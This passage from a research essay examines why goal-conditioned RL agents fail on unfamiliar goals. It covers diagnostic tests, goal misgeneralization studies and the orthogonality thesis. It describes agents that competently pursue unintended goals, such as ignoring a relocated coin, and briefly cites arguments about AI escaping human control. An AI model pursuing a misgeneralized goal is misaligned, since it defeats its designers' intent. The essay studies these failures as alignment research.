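The experimenter can also freeze most of the network and retrain only the part that encodes the goal, using goals between 10 and 20 meters. If the robot then succeeds after little practice, the frozen part could probably already produce the behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with training a model from scratch. The test therefore needs a comparison with a new network given the same amount of practice.

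The encoder's input also matters. An encoder that receives only the goal produces one fixed code for the whole trip, so the frozen part has to turn that code into hundreds of movements. If the encoder also receives the robot's state, it can change the code at every step and could learn part of the missing skill itself. A negative result is ambiguous too, because the encoder may be too small or have had too little training.

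Hong and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, in which the retrained part received both the state and the goal. The agent did better than an ordinary network but stopped improving early. They turned off hindsight relabeling during the first phase of training because it could have turned test goals into training goals. However, they divided only the value network, and the policy apparently kept training too, so the experiment can't show that the policy already had the skill.

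### Looking inside the network

A probe is a small model trained to predict the goal from the network's internal activations. If a good probe can't distinguish a 20-meter goal from a 10-meter one, the network has probably lost the information that separates them, which suggests an entangled encoding. If the probe can distinguish them, the network has kept that information, but the policy may not use it. Neither result shows whether the robot can walk the second 10 meters.

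A large probe may extract information that the policy itself can't. Running the same probe on an untrained network helps show how much the probe contributes. A probe trained only on goals up to 10 meters away may also fail at 20 meters because the probe itself extrapolates badly. A stronger test is to replace the activations for one goal with those for another while the robot moves. If the robot's behavior changes to match the new goal, the policy uses the information in those activations.

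### Measuring how actions respond to the goal

If the robot's actions don't change when the goal does, even though they should, the robot isn't using the goal properly. If it responds correctly, for example by trying to keep walking toward a goal at 20 meters, but slips each time, it more likely lacks a skill.

The experimenter has to measure at a point where the two goals require different actions. At the start of the corridor, walking forward is correct for both the 10-meter and the 20-meter goal, so taking the same action for both doesn't indicate a problem. At the 10-meter mark, the robot should stop for one goal and continue for the other. Comparing two clearly different goals there also avoids the limitation of the derivatives that Zhou and colleagues measured, which reflect only small changes.

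A robot can also succeed without using its goal. Haramati and colleagues note that if a scene has only a few possible arrangements, a robot can score well just by trying them out. They therefore kept each attempt running after the robot first reached the goal, so it had to keep the scene in the correct arrangement.

### Competent pursuit of another goal

When told to go to 20 meters, the corridor robot might walk steadily to the 10-meter mark and stay there. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study failures in which an agent keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. Their agents received no goal as input, so "goal" in that paper means whatever the agent's behavior appears to optimize.

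Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

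Reaching the coin and running to the end of the level earned the same reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity when two goals lead to the same behavior in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels. The corridor robot's training is ambiguous too, because "go to the goal" and "go to the goal, but never past 10 meters" produce the same behavior there.

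An agent can also collect coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The percentage of coins collected therefore can't show whether an agent seeks them unless it is compared with the percentage for a baseline that ignores the coin.

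To distinguish a competent agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of its path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

In the first explanation, the agent takes the path to earn some reward R, and in the second, it follows an arbitrary rule d. Here η is the weight each possibility has before anyone sees the path, not the distance measure used earlier. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 0.0674 for one that got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

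Probing is also difficult because different parts of an agent can learn different goals. In CoinRun, the critic, which estimates values, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall at the end of the level. But when researchers made the wall passable, the policy went through it in all 114 attempts that reached it. Probing the critic would therefore have given a wrong picture of what the policy was doing.

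Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting. One of their examples is an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it competently and kept losing reward.

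Another of their agents shows how a longer test can expose the wrong goal. It trained in 25-step episodes on a grid with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields for protection. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. A third agent, trained in 100-step episodes, did almost as well as the one trained in 200-step episodes. The first agent failed because the longer test led to a grid without monsters, which it had almost never seen in training.

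*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found goal misgeneralization in grid worlds even when training levels were randomized. Methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. They used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, so each agent's choices followed a fairly consistent ranking. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

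It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, it later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

The same failure can involve both an entangled encoding and pursuit of another goal. A robot told to go to 20 meters may walk to 10 because its network encodes both goals in nearly the same way. Calling this pursuit of another goal adds that the robot's behavior is coherent, which matters for the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a learned model. Better predictions usually make such an agent more capable, but if its learned reward is biased, they also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

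### A diagnosis of the corridor robot

Suppose the experimenter runs each test on the corridor robot 100 times. Waypoints alone raise its success rate at 20 meters from 5 to 8 percent. When the experimenter also resets the position reading at the 10-meter mark, the rate rises to 62 percent. The robot therefore had much of the skill it needed but couldn't use it when the numbers were unfamiliar.

The result is still below the expected 81 percent. With 100 attempts, a robot with a true success rate of 81 percent would usually score between 73 and 89 percent, so the shortfall is probably not due to chance. The experimenter then starts the robot at rest at the 10-meter mark, with the position reading set to zero, and the robot reaches the 20-meter mark 90 percent of the time. The robot probably lacks the skill of continuing from the posture in which it arrives at the waypoint.

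If the robot instead stopped at the 10-meter mark, another test could show whether it was heading for a familiar place or walking a familiar distance. The experimenter would start it at the 4-meter mark with the goal at 20 meters. The robot would stop at 10 meters in the first case and at 14 in the second.

| Outcome | Most likely verdict | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Low success even at 10 meters | Poor training; no verdict yet on the 20-meter goal | Too few attempts |
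| About 81% with waypoints alone | Entangled encoding of the distant goal | In a maze, the waypoints would also supply the route |
| Stalls at the waypoint but continues after the reset | Entangled encoding | The position reading may be at fault, not the goal |
| Stalls after the reset but succeeds from rest at 10 meters | Missing skill: continuing from the arrival posture | The robot may stop in an unusual place |
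| Fails from rest at 10 meters, even after the reset | Missing skill for that part of the corridor | A faulty reset |
| Succeeds after brief retraining of the goal encoder alone | Entangled encoding | An encoder that receives the state may learn the skill itself |
| A probe can't distinguish the 10-meter and 20-meter goals | Entangled encoding | The probe may extrapolate badly |
| Tries to walk on from 10 meters but slips | Missing skill | The floor may have changed |
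| Walks to 10 meters and stays there | Pursuit of another goal, perhaps through an entangled encoding | The robot may be stuck |

### Whether skill and goal are separate

An ordinary network mixes the state and the goal from its first layer on, so it may not have separate parts for the skill and the goal. This problem is worst for probes and partial retraining, which look for the goal in a particular place. The skill and the goal are easier to tell apart in an agent that plans, where one component predicts what actions will do and another evaluates the results.

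Even a network designed to separate the two may do so only partly. Hong and colleagues suggest limited data as one reason theirs didn't separate them fully. The design also leaves the scale of f and φ open, since multiplying f by a number and dividing φ by the same number leaves their product unchanged. This has been suggested as another reason, but it can't explain why the agent stopped improving, because a retrained φ can adjust to any such scale.

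The waypoint and reset tests don't require the network to have separate parts, because they examine the robot's behavior, such as whether some sequence of goals gets it to 20 meters. Shah and colleagues' definition likewise doesn't require the model to have an internal representation of a goal.

The answer can still be a matter of degree, because it depends on how much help the robot receives. The robot does most of the navigation itself when waypoints are 10 meters apart, but placing them 10 centimeters apart is close to steering it by remote control. A useful test would therefore report the success rate for several spacings.

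One way to express the degree is to divide the success regained by changing the inputs by the success lost on the distant goal. For the corridor robot with waypoints and the reset, this is

(62 − 5) / (81 − 5) = 75 percent

About three quarters of the shortfall therefore came from how the robot received its position and goal, and the rest probably came from the missing skill at the waypoint. That share applies only to waypoints 10 meters apart. Closer waypoints might raise the share, but the robot would then need less skill of its own.

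## What limited goal ranges mean for the orthogonality thesis

When the corridor robot's goal moved from 10 to 20 meters, its success rate fell from 90 to 5 percent, although it still had most of the skill it needed. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. An agent whose competence depends this much on its goal may be a counterexample, depending on the version of the thesis.

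### The thesis and its stronger form

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A highly intelligent machine could, for example, have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complex motivations, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination may still be hard to build.

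In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. For agents that people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains the goal very little.

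The strong form of the thesis comes from Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*. It holds that pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out which actions would achieve it. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips, so a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake shouldn't either.

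Bostrom's thesis would still hold, but the strong form would be false, if a paperclip-making machine needed ten times the computing power of an equally capable machine with an equally tractable goal.

### An argument from swapping objectives

One common defense of the thesis describes how to build such agents:

1. An intelligent agent can consist of a model that predicts the results of actions and a planner that takes an objective as input.
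2. A designer can replace the objective and leave the model and the planner unchanged.
3. The agent is then as good at finding effective plans for the new objective as it was for the old one.

If all three premises hold, equally intelligent agents can have different final goals. In the simplest design, the planner chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o|a) U(o)

P(o|a) is the model's probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) is the score that the objective gives to that outcome. Suppose one production plan would yield 10 paperclips and 2 staples, and another 3 paperclips and 8 staples. With the same predictions, the planner picks the first plan if U counts paperclips and the second if U counts staples.

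Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for agents with a separate utility function that can be replaced, but he admits that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans have no such function. One of his arguments that the thesis also holds for other designs uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the likely results of actions. A human-level agent with any goal could ask the oracle about each of its options, and together they would pursue that goal with superhuman skill. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that nobody can repurpose a superintelligence's ability to plan.

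A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) seems to illustrate this argument, since the user can change g and send the agent somewhere else without changing the network's weights. A limited goal range is a problem for the third premise. The half-circle agent accepts (0,−10) as a goal as readily as (0,10), but its competence doesn't carry over to (0,−10).

The example is imperfect, because g is an instruction and not necessarily a final goal. One could say that the corridor robot has one fixed final goal, to reach whatever position the user enters. Changing the input then doesn't change that goal, and the failure at 20 meters shows only that the robot is not very good at pursuing it. The experiments therefore bear on the thesis by analogy. If a network's skills don't carry over to a new instruction, they may not carry over to a new final goal either.

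### Possible agents and trained agents

The failures of goal-conditioned agents refute the claim that the agents people train today generally stay competent under any change of goal. They are weaker evidence about whether training tends to produce such agents as methods improve, and they hardly affect the claim that such an agent could exist.

The literature doesn't always distinguish these claims. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes one of Armstrong's formulations as ambiguous. He probably meant that few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to be making the much stronger claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to occur with any motivation.

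### Competence that belongs to a goal

Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality Is Expensive*, examines orthogonality at runtime, the ability of a single system to switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. He sets aside what he calls orthogonality in design, which concerns whether someone could design an intelligent system for any given goal. A system that keeps its world model, planner and reward function separate can switch goals at runtime, because a designer can replace one part without changing the others.

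Many trained systems have no such division. Reinforcement learning often trains a policy or a value function directly on one reward, and a policy learned for reward A may be very bad for reward B. If reward A also determines what the network learns about the world, the network doesn't encode facts that are irrelevant to A, and it can't recover them later when they matter for B.

Developers accept this limitation because such agents take little computation to run. A planner works out a new solution for every situation. An amortized system learns from many solved cases and produces an answer directly, which can be many orders of magnitude faster, according to the *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an earlier Conjecture post by Millidge, explains that outside its training distribution, an amortized agent depends entirely on how its network generalizes,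 while a planner with enough computing time can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. Millidge concludes that full orthogonality is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and computation and that nobody should expect it by default, though he leaves open how steep the trade-off is.

Robot experiments support part of this argument. In puck sliding, success dropped sharply when only the target moved to the untrained side of the table, and π0.5 failed every LangGap task with a changed destination. But graph search made a failing maze policy succeed without changing its weights, so the same walking skill could serve distant goals. These networks therefore don't necessarily store a separate skill for each goal.

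Why an agent fails therefore matters for Millidge's argument. Failures caused by missing skills are better evidence that competence is tied to particular goals than failures caused by entangled goal encodings, because in the second case the agent still has the skill.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related doubt in comments on Arbital's copy of Yudkowsky's article, *Orthogonality Thesis*. He suggested that at some level of organization, a system's behavior may have to reflect its goals, because there may be no generic behavior that can be directed toward an arbitrary goal. Systems with more complex goals would then have to do slightly more work. He thought this disadvantage would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. In his toy model, two projects compete and their productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two, so a 5 percent handicap lowers a project's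 chance of winning from 50 to about 48 percent.

### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, that all final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. On her view, agents don't divide neatly into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as intelligence increases.

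She reads the strong form as a claim about the length of computer programs:

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + constant

K is the length of the code. Suppose the code for a certain level of intelligence takes 1,000,000 bits and the description of a paperclip goal takes 1,000. The strong form implies that a paperclip maker of that intelligence takes about 1,001,000 bits. If it needed another 200,000 bits of special machinery, the strong form would be false. Taylor expects the formula to fail in the other direction too, because an agent's values can reuse concepts that its reasoning already needs. Such values take fewer bits to add, so some combinations of intelligence and goal are more natural than others.

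Taylor also argues that learning can disrupt the terms in which an agent defines its goal. A utility function assigns scores to things the agent believes exist. As the agent learns better physics, its beliefs about what exists change, and "paperclip" may no longer be a natural category. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry the old scores over to the things the agent now believes exist.

She also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing only its behavior. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks a cold winter and a warm one are equally likely. Stocking coats is worth 6 in a cold winter, stocking hats is worth 4 in a warm one, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Coats then have an expected value of 3 and hats of 2. A second shopkeeper thinks a cold winter has a probability of 2/3 but cares half as much about what happens in one, so coats have an expected value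 of 2/3 · 3 = 2 and hats of 1/3 · 4 = 1.33. Both shopkeepers stock coats, and they would agree on every other choice of this kind. The same problem arises with the corridor robot that walks to 10 meters and stays there, because it may have an objective that ends at 10 meters or a false estimate that it can't get any farther.

Limited goal ranges only partly support Taylor's position. They show that trained agents often don't consist of a general skill plus a goal that can be swapped out. But a trained network is rarely the shortest program for its task, so the amount of goal-specific material in its weights is weak evidence about K. Most of her arguments are also about how values change as an agent becomes more intelligent, while the experiments keep the agent fixed and change its goal.

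*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that a complete separation of intelligence and values is highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well explain how animal intelligence arose, but it doesn't show what an existing intelligence can be used for. Armstrong observes that people will put great effort into almost any task at gunpoint or for a salary, and that the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. People can evidently use evolved abilities for goals that evolution never selected for. But they often need training for a new job, which fits Millidge's claim that flexibility involves a trade-off.

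### One working design is enough for possibility

Defenders of the thesis can reply that it only says such agents can exist, so a single working design is enough. Arbital states that particular architectures may be unable to accept every goal. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can only care about direct functions of its sensory data.

The half-circle task supports this reply. The rule clip(g − s, −1, 1) reaches every goal on the plane, and it is no longer or slower for goals in the lower half than in the upper half. Even the strong form of the thesis is therefore true in this small world. Several of the trained networks failed badly because of their data and training, not because goals in the lower half are incompatible with skill.

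A point moving on a plane is much simpler than an intelligent agent, though. The simplest known designs for a general intelligence whose goal can be freely chosen are formulas that require enormous computing power. Arbital argues that nobody has given a reason why efficient versions should exist for only some tractable goals. Armstrong adds that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that, for some goal, a highly motivated society with a million years and vast resources could not build an efficient agent. These arguments are good reasons to believe that such agents are possible, but they are weaker support for the strong form because, as Christiano pointed out in his comments, the properties of agents with unlimited computing power are not evidence about efficiency. The arguments also give no basis for predicting what a trained agent will do with a goal it has never received.

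### Search with learned parts

A second reply is that explicit search keeps the objective separate from the rest of the agent. Sobal and colleagues came close to the swap the argument describes when they switched their planner from pursuit to escape without retraining its model.

However, the planner can only work as well as its model, and the failures in *AnyGoal* showed that the training data limit the model whatever the objective is.

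A model can also depend on the old objective more directly. MuZero, a game-playing system introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), searches with a learned model that only has to predict what matters for planning, such as rewards and the values of positions, rather than the whole environment. If the coins in a game were purely decorative, such a model could leave them out. If a designer then changed the objective to "collect coins", the planner would be unable to predict where the coins are.

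*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model generally can't evaluate policies accurately, and that its errors grow as policies differ more from the one that collected the data. These errors prevented effective planning from scratch. MuZero also learns a policy that suggests promising moves, which, the study found, keep the search in areas where the model is more accurate. A new objective could require moves that the old policy rarely suggests, in areas where the model is less accurate. This last point is an inference, because the study varied the policy and not the objective.

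A planner that looks 15 steps ahead and then relies on a learned value function also depends on what that function learned about the old goals. If the objective were replaced without retraining the value function, the planner would still score the ends of its plans by the old goals.

Search therefore makes the objective easy to replace, but the agent keeps its competence only if its model is accurate and doesn't depend on earlier goals. A perfect simulator, as in chess, meets both conditions. Conjecture's post notes that a chess program can play arbitrarily well with only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortized player has to see millions of games.

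Most practical systems use learned policies or values to guide a search, and Millidge expects future systems to do the same. Training might also produce a planner inside a network that nobody designed to plan. He thinks this would be difficult within a single pass through a network of fixed depth, but easier when a model's outputs feed back in as inputs, as they do when a language model writes out its reasoning. If training does produce such planners, trained agents could become more flexible about their goals than their architecture suggests.

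### World models inside goal-conditioned policies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a goal-conditioned policy that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must encode a model of its environment. This makes it less plausible that a broadly competent agent stores its competence separately for each goal. The proof recovers the model by giving the policy either-or goals and observing its choices. For example, an agent might have to choose between making a certain push succeed at most 30 times in 100 and making it succeed more often. A competent agent picks the option that is more likely to work, so its choice reveals something about the push's true success rate.

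Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate recovered from the policy. The theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

Here n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence the agent can handle. The failure rate δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on sequences of 10,001 subgoals would still have to encode the probability to within about 0.02.

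An accurate world model is useful for any well-defined objective, including ones the agent never trained on. If a designer can extract the model and plan with it, adopting a new goal mainly takes computation and requires no new experience. Richens and colleagues also tested model extraction on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered models had a low average error. An agent may therefore fail at a goal even when it has the knowledge needed to reach it.

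The theorem doesn't apply to every agent with a limited goal range. It assumes a finite, fully observed environment and an agent that is competent at goals that test the transitions in question. An agent that has never been in the lower half of the plane has no such competence there, so we can't use the theorem to infer what it knows about that region. The theorem also doesn't cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve with its next action even if its policy contains no information about the environment's transition probabilities. Where the theorem does apply, it shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

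### Harder goals and familiar goals

Some failures are not evidence for or against the thesis, because the new goal is harder. The strong form explicitly allows for this, since it is limited to what the goal's tractability permits. But two ordinary trips in a row should have succeeded 81 percent of the time, so added difficulty explains only 9 points of the corridor robot's 85-point drop. Difficulty doesn't explain the half-circle failure either, because moving down is exactly as hard as moving up. With a few dozen demonstrations, π0.5 learned one of the tasks it had failed, which suggests that the task was not too hard for it. It is less clear whether difficulty explains the six-cube failures, because the tests included no agent trained on six cubes.

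Defenders can also point out that goal swaps work within the training range, and that this range may be very wide. A commenter on Millidge's post suggests that large pretrained models are good at any goal plausible under their training distribution, which includes most goals humans would have. If so, the remaining limits might matter little in practice, but the orthogonality thesis is about more or less any goal, including ones no human has had.

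Agents can also fail on goals inside their training range. Dash's grid agents often did, and training on distant goals made cloned policies worse at nearby ones.

### What counts as equal intelligence

The third premise is that the agent plans equally well after the swap, which requires a way to measure an agent's intelligence. Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI relies on two different notions of intelligence. The claim that AI could reach superintelligence and escape human control requires general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. They conclude that the two claims can't be premises in the same argument. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental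 intelligence is enough for both.

If instrumental intelligence means being able to serve any goal, an agent with a narrow goal range doesn't have much of it. Its failures on new goals then aren't a counterexample to the thesis, because the agent was never highly intelligent. But applying this defense to every such failure makes the thesis true by definition, since any agent that lost competence after its goal changed would count as unintelligent. Arbital rejects that kind of defense and presents the thesis as an empirical claim. A fair test would have to measure the agent's intelligence on one set of goals before giving it a goal outside that set.

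### Results that would count for each side

Failures of trained networks, however many, cannot refute the claim that an efficient agent could exist for every tractable goal. Refuting it would require an argument that at least one such goal has no possible efficient design. Experiments can test whether trained agents stay competent on goals outside their training range, and whether better training helps.

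| Experiment | Result that favors separable goals | Result that favors Millidge's view |
|---|---|---|
| Give a trained planner a new objective and retrain only its value function | It soon matches an agent trained on that objective from the start | It needs about as much training as a new agent |
| With equal computing budgets, compare one agent trained on many goals with specialists trained on one goal each | The specialists' advantage shrinks toward zero as budgets grow | The advantage persists or grows |
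| Extract a world model from a policy that fails at an untrained goal, then plan with it | The planner reaches the goal | The model is wrong where the goal requires it to be right |
| Compare larger and larger agents on untrained goals with agents trained on those goals | The gap closes with size | The gap stays the same while success on trained goals improves |

The comparison with specialists comes closest to measuring the trade-off Millidge describes, and it also bears on the strong form of the thesis. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that orthogonality would hold if a paperclip maximizer could have about 95 percent of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent. Christiano wanted efficiency to approach 100 percent as systems become more sophisticated. A lasting specialist advantage of 3 percent would therefore meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's. Even then,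 the advantage would be evidence about the efficiency lost by switching goals at runtime, not by pursuing paperclips, because a designer who wants paperclips can train a paperclip specialist.

Results on the effect of model size are still scattered. The Transformer that Jung and colleagues tested did worse on untrained goals than a simpler network, which favors Millidge's view. But both networks learned from the same limited region, and more varied data helped π0.7 with new tasks. A fair test of size would therefore also have to vary the range of the data.
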